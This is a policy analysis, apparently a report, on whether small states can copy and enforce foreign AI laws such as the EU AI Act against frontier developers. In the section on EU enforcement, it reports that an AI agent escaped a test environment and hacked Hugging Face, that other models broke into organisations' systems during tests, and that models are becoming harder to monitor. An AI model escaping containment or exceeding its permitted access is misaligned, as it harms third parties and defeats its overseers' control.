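Massey and Ferrier (2026), in *AI Regulation*, compared AI laws around the world for New Zealand businesses and found no general AI statute in Britain, Australia, Canada or New Zealand. Britain's government has promised a narrower law for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Parliament has not passed one. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the coming session, included no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the government's wider programme includes a few measures affecting AI.

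Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights then asked for much more in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. After an inquiry that drew more than 70 written submissions, it described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also thinks developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Ministers do not have to accept any of this, but if they did, Commonwealth drafters would have a common-law text with bans and risk levels that might look a good deal like the EU's.

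Canada came closest to passing a general law, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The government has since introduced a social media bill with safety duties for AI chatbots. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing law and voluntary standards. From 10 December 2026, many Australian organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computers to make certain important decisions. India's government concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that existing laws were enough for now.

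American states have written frontier AI laws for common-law systems. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) makes the largest developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year. No small state appears to have used either as a model. Both laws apply to a few very large companies and do not cover hiring software or credit scoring, which are more likely to worry a ministry in Kingston or Suva. Colorado passed a law on such uses in 2024 but has since replaced it with a narrower one.

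### What small states have adopted

| State | Legal tradition | Instrument and status | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Common law | National strategy, 2025; no AI statute | OECD AI Principles |
| Fiji, Samoa and other Pacific Islands Forum members | Mostly common law | Regional principles, 2026; voluntary | Regional text using international terms |
| Jamaica | Common law | Task force recommendations; not law | No single model; UNESCO active in the region |
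| Trinidad and Tobago | Common law | Ministry for AI since 2025; no AI statute | UNESCO's method for assessing readiness |
| Mauritius | Mixed | Strategy, 2018; binding rules on automated investment advice, 2021 | Its own financial regulator |
| Lesotho | Mixed | Draft policy | No foreign statute identified |
| Brunei | Common law and Islamic law | Guide, 2025; voluntary | The guide of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc |
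| Singapore | Common law | Model framework, 2019; voluntary | Its own |
| El Salvador | Civil law | AI promotion statute, 2025; in force | No clear foreign model |
| Costa Rica | Civil law | Strategy, 2024; several bills | International principles; EU-style risk levels in some bills |
| Switzerland | Civil law | Plan for targeted changes to existing laws | Council of Europe convention on AI |
| Kyrgyzstan | Civil law | AI chapter in its Digital Code, 2025 | Closest to the EU's risk approach |

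Hardly any of these instruments give people new rights or companies new duties. UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, published an AI policy roadmap for the Caribbean in 2021 with help from Jamaica's broadcasting regulator. The EU's 2008 trade agreement with Caribbean states pushed them to pass data protection laws, but no treaty requires them to pass an AI law.

Pacific states share a position on AI but have no common AI law. At their 2026 meeting in Palau, leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum endorsed the region's first set of AI principles and agreed to consider a full governance framework in 2027 (Ligaiula 2026). The leaders want AI to be "human-centred, inclusive and aligned with Pacific values". Their principles include transparency, accountability, safety and human oversight, as almost every international text on AI does. They added principles on protecting Pacific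 languages and traditional knowledge, and on the energy that digital infrastructure uses. Fiji and Vanuatu copied an online safety statute from a neighbour, but Australia and New Zealand, the neighbours with the most drafters, have had no AI statute for them to copy.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists 13 African countries that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Of these, only Lesotho and Mauritius have fewer than 10 million people. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy shares some language with the EU AI Act but groups the risks differently, with one category for environmental harm, including electronic waste and data centres' water use, and another for threats to African values. Bills in two larger common-law countries also differ from the EU Act. Nigeria's would require risk assessment but has no risk levels, while Kenya's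 would set up a society to promote ethical AI and would license the technology.

Mauritius is unusual among small states in having binding AI rules. Since 2021 its financial regulator has required a licence for firms that give investment advice through AI with little human involvement. Financial services make up much of the country's economy, so it already had a local industry to reassure and a regulator in place, both of which it would have lacked for a general AI law.

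The clearest case of copied guidance is in South-East Asia. ASEAN published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024 and organised it under the same four headings as Singapore's earlier framework, from "internal governance structures and measures" to communication with the people affected. Brunei, with under half a million people, then issued a national guide with almost the same title as ASEAN's. Han-Wei Liu, a law professor in Singapore, finds that the ASEAN guides also closely match OECD, UNESCO and UN texts. But Liu rejects the common description of the region as a "rule-taker", according to the abstract in Solum (2026), *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, partly because its members legislate so differently at home, from Vietnam's comprehensive statute to Thailand's draft bill. That is a good argument about Vietnam, which has 100 million people, but Brunei's guide fits the "rule-taker"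 description better.

El Salvador passed an AI statute in early 2025, before almost any other small state. The law aims to attract developers, and it creates a national AI agency and a register for those who want the law's benefits. Unlike the EU AI Act, it does not assign duties by level of risk. El Salvador has about six million people and a civil-law system, and its drafters could have used the Spanish text of the EU Act without translation. But they wanted investment, and a law full of duties would not have helped them compete for it.

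In 2023, members of Costa Rica's Congress asked ChatGPT to write an AI bill that would suit the country's constitution, then introduced the result. The bill proposed a new regulator guided by accountability, explainability, the prevention of bias and respect for human rights. These principles resemble those in OECD and UNESCO texts, probably because texts like these are common online. Later Costa Rican bills used risk levels closer to the EU's, but the country does not appear to have passed a general AI law.

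In 2025 the Swiss government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and change existing laws where necessary, although it had ample resources to write or copy a full AI law. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, writes that Swiss officials want enough compatibility with the EU to protect their exporters, but are wary of adding EU-style requirements at home.

### New Zealand adopts the OECD principles

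New Zealand, like Switzerland, had the staff to adapt a foreign statute but decided not to. In June 2024 its cabinet adopted the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to DLA Piper's *Quick on the uptake?* (2025). Under the principles, which no court enforces, AI should support inclusive growth, respect human rights and democratic values, and be transparent, explainable, robust, secure and safe, and somebody should be accountable for how it works. The minister responsible, Judith Collins, told cabinet colleagues that existing laws should act as guardrails, with new rules only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *From innovation to implementation* (2024).

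A year later, the business ministry (MBIE) published *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). New Zealand had been the only OECD country without such a strategy. The ministry states that adopting the principles requires no "additional regulatory overlay" and that they only guide how existing law applies to AI. It also argues that New Zealand should concentrate on using AI that others build, because developing a foundation model often costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

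The strategy treats uncertainty about regulation as one reason firms hold back on AI. In a 2024 survey, 68% of small and medium-sized New Zealand businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38% in Australia. But Australia had no AI statute either, so the gap must have other causes, which may include differences between the surveys.

New Zealand's existing law also has gaps. On paper, job applicants have more protection against automated decisions in Barbados than in New Zealand. The Law Commission has begun a review of automated decisions, though Massey and Ferrier describe it as covering public bodies rather than private employers. In May 2026 the Ministry for Regulation added guidance for regulatory agencies on human oversight, transparency and fairness.

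New Zealand's business ministry also published guidance for companies, and used AI to help write it. The guidance refers to the "Commerce Act 2001", which does not exist. DLA Piper's lawyers noticed that the ministry must have meant the Commerce Act 1986, but they could not tell whether a person or the software had made the mistake. The ministry has plenty of lawyers and the country's statutes are all online, so a smaller government that drafts this way should expect to miss more errors.

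New Zealand's approach could hurt its trade, according to Andrew Lensen, who lectures in AI at Victoria University of Wellington. He told The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* that New Zealand's trading partners "all have some version of AI regulations" and that the country risks looking like one nobody wants to trade with. His claim about trading partners is true only if guidance and privacy law count as regulation, since Australia and Britain have no general AI statute. Despite New Zealand's restraint, its exporters must still follow the EU AI Act when they sell AI tools in the EU.

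Another objection is that New Zealand needs a statute but should not import one. The Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands and treasured possessions. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty argue that Māori communities have similar collective rights over data about them, and a duty to act as its guardians. The EU AI Act focuses mainly on product safety and individual rights. "An imported regulatory model will not automatically reflect those obligations," Mark Easton said in IT Brief New Zealand's *NZ faces legal and sovereignty risks as EU AI rules take effect* (2026). Easton runs Nodero, a digital consultancy that could gain work if the government took this advice. The problem is real, though, because recordings of Māori speech are valuable to outside developers as well as to Māori organisations such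 as Te Hiku Media, which has built a model that transcribes Māori speech with 92% accuracy.

Under this argument, Parliament could not copy the EU Act word for word, but it could copy most of it and add a part on Māori data. Kahn-Freund would have asked about power here, because tribes are organised political bodies and European regulators were not designed to work with them. The argument also applies to the OECD principles that New Zealand did import, which do not mention treaties between states and indigenous peoples. The country's Algorithm Charter, which government agencies have signed since 2020, includes Treaty commitments, but it is voluntary and does not cover private firms.

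Before New Zealand's November 2026 election, the opposition Labour Party proposed a mixture of borrowed and local rules, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). Labour would create an AI office in the prime minister's department, expand the role of a planned online safety regulator and ban non-consensual deepfake pornography. It would also work with Māori tribes on who collects, owns and governs their data. Its leader, Chris Hipkins, made no apology for the resemblance to Australia's plans and said that alignment would help businesses and artists who work in both countries. David Seymour, the regulation minister, replied that New Zealand already regulated AI and had Netsafe for online safety.

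### The Commonwealth's unfinished model law

The Commonwealth Secretariat may eventually offer small member states a ready-made AI statute. Ministers asked the Secretariat to extend its work on digital assets to AI, according to Islands Business' *Commonwealth creates model laws for global AI regulation*. Luis Franceschi, then an assistant secretary-general, said the members' common-law heritage would let them share legal materials and experience. Elizabeth Macharia, who then ran the Secretariat's rule of law section, wanted to stop governments paying separately for the same work.

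Law ministers and officials from 34 countries met in Fiji in February 2026, and the ministers agreed that the Commonwealth should lead in developing "shared principles, guidance, and model frameworks" for AI, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association's *Strengthening the Rule of Law for a Resilient Future* (2026). The Commonwealth Secretariat lists AI among the subjects of its model texts, but it does not appear to have published a model AI statute that a parliament could enact. Its online AI page collects members' own policies and laws.

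AI was also a minor item on the ministers' agenda. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth citizens to benefit from stronger legal protections agreed by law ministers* (2026) summarises the meeting without mentioning AI. The Commonwealth's (2026) announcement after its leaders' summit in Antigua and Barbuda that November doesn't mention AI either, and highlights trade, investment, renewable energy and skills.

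At the same Fiji meeting, ministers endorsed a model law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of an asset such as the US dollar. The text came out in June, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *New Commonwealth model law to help countries regulate stablecoins* (2026). If a model law for AI took two years, as the one for virtual assets did, it would arrive in 2028. It may well take longer, because AI has no equivalent of FATF's detailed standards on money laundering. The Commonwealth's experts would first have to choose between the EU's risk levels, Britain's reliance on existing regulators and California's focus on frontier developers, and their governments disagree about which to choose.

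In the meantime, the Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium lets members cooperate on AI, though it does not supply the missing statute. Nazam Laila, a researcher at Chatham House, said in the Commonwealth Secretariat's *AI governance through a Commonwealth lens* (2025) that very few existing governance frameworks had been written with vulnerable postcolonial countries in mind. Laila sees the consortium as a place where these countries could bargain together.

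### How many countries have followed the EU AI Act?

In 2025 Bologa concluded that the EU AI Act was inspiring few other countries. Peru had passed laws that echoed it, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and South Korea had borrowed its terms but not most of its mechanisms. Bologa cites several explanations from other scholars. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. The EU also legislated before the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe had finished their own work. Companies also have to pay for documentation and checks before they sell anything.

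The list has changed since then. Canada's bill has lapsed, while Kazakhstan and Vietnam have passed general AI laws. At least four countries have now enacted a general AI law that puts stricter duties on riskier systems, not counting EU and EEA states or countries that hope to join the EU. They are Kazakhstan, Peru, South Korea and Vietnam. Brazil, Colombia and Thailand have bills of this kind. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024, and the bill was before a special committee of the lower house in July 2026. It would require impact assessments and human oversight for high-risk systems, with fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue.

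This count is generous. South Korea would not qualify as a follower if the definition required the EU's checks before sale and penalties on a similar scale. Its law lets developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, makes outside certification optional and caps fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for using a banned practice.

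None of the seven has fewer than 10 million people, whichever way one counts. No small state outside Europe appears to have copied the EU AI Act as a whole. Kyrgyzstan, with about seven million people, comes closest. Its Digital Code sets extra duties for high-risk AI, but these form one chapter of a much broader law. So the claim that the Act has few imitators is getting weaker for middle-sized countries but still holds for small ones.

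It may be too early to judge how widely AI laws will spread. Data privacy laws spread to only about three countries a year, and four AI laws in about two years is not much slower. The EU has also postponed its rules on high-risk AI until December 2027, so other governments cannot yet learn whether those rules work.

### Family, region, trade or soft law?

All seven countries on the list, and Kyrgyzstan, have civil-law systems, although Vietnam's also has Soviet roots. No common-law country has enacted a law like the EU's. But El Salvador and Switzerland, which also have civil-law systems, chose something quite different, and Canada, a mostly common-law country, considered the European approach in a bill. Legal family probably mattered because common-law states had no model AI act from their own tradition to copy. If Britain had passed an AI act in 2024, some Caribbean or Pacific state would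 very likely have copied it by now, as several did with the Data Protection Act 1998.

Regional bodies have had more influence. Brunei's guide came through ASEAN, and Fiji and Samoa have AI principles because the Pacific Islands Forum wrote them. With a regional text, a government with no AI specialists doesn't have to choose among foreign rules, and the text can address local concerns such as Pacific languages. New Zealand's Labour Party also looked to a neighbour, Australia, for its proposal. But Australia shares New Zealand's legal tradition and is one of its largest markets, so it is unclear from the proposal whether region, legal tradition or trade mattered most.

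Trade is a weaker reason to copy AI rules than it was to copy data protection rules, because the AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. A Barbadian company that sells recruitment software in Germany must meet the EU's requirements for each product, and it gains nothing if Barbados has the same law. The nearest equivalent is a provision that lets testing bodies in a non-EU country certify high-risk systems if that country has an agreement with the EU. This matters to Switzerland, which has such testing bodies and exports medical devices, but is of little use to Samoa.

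Most of what small states have actually adopted is international soft law. The OECD's and UNESCO's principles are short, already agreed and compatible with almost any legal system. They also take almost no effort to adopt, and New Zealand's ministry said they required no new regulation. We may therefore learn little from a government's decision to sign up about what it will do. Soft law does shape later statutes, though, because drafters tend to start from the definitions they already have. New Zealand's strategy uses the OECD's definition of AI as a "machine-based system" that can infer from inputs and generate outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU AI Act uses both phrases because its legislators aligned their definition with the OECD's. If Jamaica or Fiji one day passes an AI act with the same words, they will be poor evidence that its drafters copied the EU rather than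 the OECD.

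## Can a small state enforce a copied rule against a frontier AI developer?

A small state could quickly copy the EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, since the EU publishes them in 24 languages. To enforce them, its regulator would need to find out what a company in San Francisco does with its own models and have some way to hold that company to account.

### What the laws demand

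*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI. They include six bills from US states, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the voluntary commitments that leading companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce the risks they find. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for developers to protect their models' weights. Many require developers to report serious incidents. New York's deadline is 72 hours, while the deadlines in California and the EU depend on severity.

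| Duty | What the developer does | What a regulator needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publishes its main risks, safeguards and security measures, and keeps them up to date | The company's internal records, to compare what it does with what it published |
| Risk assessment | Tests whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon | Access to the model, computing power and specialists who can repeat the tests |
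| Incident reports | Tells an authority when something goes seriously wrong | The company's logs, or another source that reveals incidents it did not report |
| Protection of weights | Stops outsiders and unauthorised staff from stealing the model | Security experts with access to the company's systems |

A small state would gain little by copying only the duty to publish safety frameworks, because anyone can already read them on the companies' websites. Even deciding which models a law covers requires information that the company holds. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and developers do not always disclose how many operations they used.

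Compulsory outside audits would suit a small regulator better, because the developer would pay for the specialists. California and New York dropped this requirement from their bills and ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but Illinois recently made audits compulsory. A small state that copied Illinois would still need a way to make the developer hand over the auditor's report.

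### Reaching a company abroad

International law lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has effects on its territory, so Fiji could pass a law that applies to any developer with Fijian users. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly deny a connection to Fiji, since both publish lists of the countries they serve. But if a developer ignored the law, international law would bar Fiji from sending officials to enforce it in another country without that country's permission.

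Australia, a much larger country, had trouble enforcing its rules against a foreign company in 2024. X had blocked a video of a stabbing in Australia only, and the country's eSafety Commissioner tried to make it hide the video from users everywhere. A federal judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, partly because an American court was very unlikely to enforce it.

A regulator and a foreign developer can end up disputing whether a notice was validly served before they argue about whether the developer broke the rule. The 1965 Hague Service Convention sets out how to deliver court papers abroad, but it covers only civil and commercial cases, and a regulator's penalty notice may be neither. When Britain's Ofcom emailed its demands to 4chan, an American message board, the site's lawyers replied that email was not valid service and sued Ofcom in a US court. Ofcom fined 4chan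 £20,000 in October 2025, and the lawyers said the site would not pay.

Collecting a fine is harder still. Courts in common-law countries traditionally refuse to enforce another state's penalties, and most American states have adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments that excludes fines. In 2022 the French and Greek data protection regulators each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that the GDPR applied to it. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it complied. If France cannot collect from a company of Clearview's size, Barbados is unlikely to collect from OpenAI. Singapore and Ireland are better placed, because several leading AI companies have offices, staff and bank accounts there.

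A government can block a service, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok. Internet providers can cut off a chatbot's website, and app stores can remove its app, though some users will bypass the block with a virtual private network. It is harder to block a model that local banks and software firms reach through foreign cloud servers, and practically impossible to block one whose weights people have already downloaded. Blocking also hurts the state that does it. Samoan schools and businesses, for example, would lose a tool that they may have no good substitute for, while the developer would barely notice losing its Samoan users.

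### Local representatives

Some laws try to solve the problem of notice by requiring a foreign company to appoint a local representative. Under the EU AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the AI Office's questions and must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

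South Korea also requires foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent, but only large ones, such as those with at least a million daily users in the country. A small state copying this rule would have to lower that number, since most small states do not have a million people online.

A representative gives a regulator an easy way to deliver notices to a developer, but it doesn't make fines easy to collect, because the representative may be a law firm with none of the developer's money. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court held that a claimant could not sue a company's GDPR representative for the company's own breaches. A legislature could make representatives liable for developers' breaches, but then fewer firms would take the job, and those that did would charge more.

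Brazil enforced the duty to name a legal representative against X in 2024. X had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name one, so a Supreme Court judge blocked the network nationwide. The court also froze the local accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X named a representative, paid its fines and was back within six weeks. But Brazil has more than 200 million people, and X had millions of users there. A developer that faces the same demand in a country of 300,000 might find it cheaper to leave.

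### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in August, provides the most detailed evidence on what governments have tried. A "middle power" here is a jurisdiction that has some influence over how people use AI but is not home to a frontier developer. The paper covers the EU, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

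Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They kept 101 texts that either defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences, which are cases where a full search found nothing on a subject. An AI model proposed the coding for about four-fifths of these records, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

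Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Of the 20 binding texts, 15 do not define general-purpose AI, so a developer cannot easily tell whether they cover its model. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategies, which are not binding.

The gap is clearest in testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing, but only six are in binding law, and under most of the 136 the company tests its own system. They state in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in the body of the paper they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one. The safer conclusion is that, among the twenty jurisdictions studied, only the EU and probably South Korea have such a duty. Only EU law in the sample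 requires developers to report serious incidents, though the sample excludes the United States, where California and New York laws require such reports. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

The method has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so it is not surprising that the EU covers them best. They left out national security law and court decisions, and they recorded what the texts require but not what happens in practice. In Japan, for example, an expert told them that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order, although it is not legally binding.

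Only two of the twenty, Singapore and Switzerland, clearly have fewer than 10 million people, and Israel has about 10 million. Singapore has 13 relevant texts, but its framework for generative AI only recommends reporting serious incidents and sets no threshold for seriousness. Switzerland has a single text, which expert reviewers attributed to its reliance on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU. Israel has three texts, none of them binding law. If these rich states have placed no binding duties on developers, poorer ones are unlikely to do so soon.

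A finding about financial regulators may apply better to small states. The five texts on financial services include no statute, but four of them contain 15 of the 55 provisions that the researchers class as enforceable guidance. A bank obeys its regulator's guidance because the regulator can take away its licence. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells the firms it supervises to file a report when suspicious activity involves generative AI or deepfakes. Small states with banks already have regulators of this kind, and Mauritius has used its regulator to license automated investment advice. But a financial regulator can reach only the firms it supervises, and it usually learns of an AI failure only if the failure causes something that older rules cover, such as fraud or a data breach.

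### Colombia's bill

Colombia, with more than 50 million people, is included here only as a larger comparison. Its House of Representatives is considering Bill 025 of 2026, which would classify AI systems by risk and require impact assessments, human oversight and monitoring. *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (Arias Rivera, 2026) objects that the bill copies the Act's structure without the institutions that make it work. The EU has a market of hundreds of millions of people, national regulators and technical staff. Colombia would need officials who understand AI systems and can inspect them, and the bill doesn't make clear who they would be or who would pay them.

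Arias Rivera also expects the bill to put the burden on the wrong companies. A small Colombian firm that builds a service on a foreign model may have no access to the model's training data, test results or safeguards, so it cannot properly assess or audit the model. The foreign developer has all of this but is much harder for Colombia to reach. The bill could therefore burden Colombian companies while doing little to constrain the developers of the most powerful systems.

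The bill's sponsors, members of a party that has since left government, say it would make AI development ethical and responsible. The bill also addresses some of the criticism. It names the science ministry as the national AI authority, and it requires public consultation and a reasoned decision before the ministry changes the list of high-risk uses. Only bodies that already have the legal power could take final action against a system.

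The complaint about burdens is partly that the copy is not close enough. The EU Act places most duties for a high-risk system on the company that provides it and lighter ones on the company that uses it. A closer copy would protect the small Colombian firm on paper, but the provider would still be abroad. The complaint about institutions is harder to answer, and it is stronger for Jamaica, which has not finished setting up its data protection regulator.

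### What a customer can ask for

In many small states, the government is one of the biggest local buyers of AI. *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026), a report by the UN's development agency, UNDP, draws on workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories. Its central finding is that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI outside any AI policy, when they buy a system, sign a supplier's contract, accept a software update or start using a tool without clear guidance. The report does not rank the countries or recommend one set of rules for all of them. Its evidence comes from participants in UNDP's own programme, so it shows where officials think the decisions are made, but not how often a better contract would have prevented harm.

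The finding suggests that a small state could enforce some rules through its purchasing contracts, without depending on foreign courts. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to pay for a system unless the supplier provides test results, reports failures within a fixed time and gives notice before changing the underlying model. If the supplier breaks the contract, the ministry can withhold payment. Its bargaining power is limited because a frontier developer offers most customers standard terms, but several governments buying together would have more.

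Private companies can also struggle to get information from AI suppliers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) compares South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt by applying the same business situations to each, such as a bank that uses a European supplier's AI. All four have rules on data protection, cybersecurity, outsourcing and financial services that cover parts of the problem, but these do not settle who counts as the provider, which systems are high-risk or who must supply the evidence. The supplier usually holds that evidence and may refuse to share it on grounds of security or intellectual property.

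Okoro and Radeljić therefore recommend that firms list their AI systems, identify their role in each one and include access to evidence in their contracts. The study uses only documents, and it describes important high-risk rules as applying from August 2026, although the EU had already postponed them. Its cases are also far larger than any small state. But the advice about contracts depends little on a country's size, and a bank in Mauritius could follow it without a new law.

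### What the EU can do

Until August 2026 even the EU relied on companies' goodwill. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered the agency access.

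The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, just after a series of serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Foo (2026) reported that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public.

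*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in late August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By October the inquiry had narrowed, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

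In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

If the answers do not satisfy the Commission, it has several further steps, which European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out in detail:

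- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer may have to give them the source code, the weights and the same access as its own employees, and may have to switch off logs that would record what they do.
- It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.
- In an emergency it can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.
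- It can open proceedings that may end in a fine. The company then gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

The EU fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

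The EU might not win. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the hacks, because it exempts research and the hacks happened during tests. The Commission could argue instead that the companies failed to assess risks properly while doing internal research. A small state that copied the Act word for word would also have copied the exemption, and would face the same argument with fewer lawyers.

The EU also has limited staff. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Office has more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That unit alone is larger than all the government drafting offices Fa'asau counted in the Pacific in 2010 combined. Even so, in an open letter to EU leaders summarised by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies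 declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Could small states rely on the EU's findings?

Under a 2025 European Commission regulation, national regulators in EU member states can ask for help from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model by majority vote, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A small member state such as Malta can therefore draw on experts it could not easily employ itself, but Barbados, which is outside the EU, has no right to the panel's help.

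A state outside the EU would also struggle to get the Commission's evidence. The Commission must protect business secrets in its files, and the accused company may use documents from those files only for that case or related cases under the AI Act. A regulator in Barbados could read a published decision but probably not the test results behind it. Barbadian courts might want proof that the regulator could not supply.

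A simpler approach is to give the EU's decision legal effect in the small state. Caribbean countries already do something similar with medicines. The Caribbean Public Health Agency reviews drugs that trusted foreign regulators have approved and recommends them to its members, so each country doesn't have to repeat the trials. An AI law could provide that, once the Commission has ordered a model off the EU market, public bodies must stop using it and banks must tell their regulator if they depend on it. Both duties would fall on local organisations, which a local regulator has power over. To avoid leaving the decision entirely to the EU, the law could require a minister to confirm each order.

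Relying on EU enforcement would work only if the EU acted, and it has not yet fined an AI developer or ordered a model off the market under its AI Act. An EU decision might also overlook local problems, since the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. If a model worked badly in Samoan or helped fraudsters target Fijian pensioners, the Commission would have little reason to open a case.

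Small states could still give the Commission evidence. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could record serious incidents under the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice and share them with the AI Office, which has the power to question the developer. They warn that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda. But for a state with one or two officials to spare, keeping such a record is much more realistic than inspecting a frontier model. The record would also help the state's ministries decide which systems to stop buying.

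## Does copying gain or lose a small state influence over frontier AI?

Influence over frontier AI can mean getting a developer to comply with a rule or having a say in what the rule contains. Norwegian companies that sell AI in the EU already follow the EU AI Act, on which Norway had no vote. In other cases, governments help write international texts that no company has to obey. A state that copies a foreign law may gain compliance from developers but give up its say in the law's content.

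### Ten small markets, one rule

Suppose a frontier developer cares only about money, earns $1 million after ordinary costs from each small country it serves, and would have to spend $5 million once to meet a safety rule. These numbers are invented.

| Situation (invented figures) | Earnings | Cost of the rule | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state writes its own rule | $1 million | $5 million | Leaves |
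| Ten states write ten different rules | $10 million | $50 million | Leaves all ten |
| Ten states adopt the same rule | $10 million | $5 million | Stays and complies |
| Ten states adopt the same rule, each with local changes that cost $0.6 million to meet | $10 million | $11 million | Leaves all ten |
| One state copies a rule the developer already meets for the EU | $1 million | Almost nothing | Stays and complies |

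Five states with an identical rule are enough for the developer to break even. Local changes can cancel the whole gain from acting together, even if each parliament thinks its own change is trivial.

If a small state copies the EU AI Act, a developer that has already paid to comply to reach the EU's 450 million consumers has no reason to leave. But the developer would have done the same work if the small state had passed no law. If that state later adds its own $2 million test, the developer will leave, whereas it would stay and run the test if ten states required it together.

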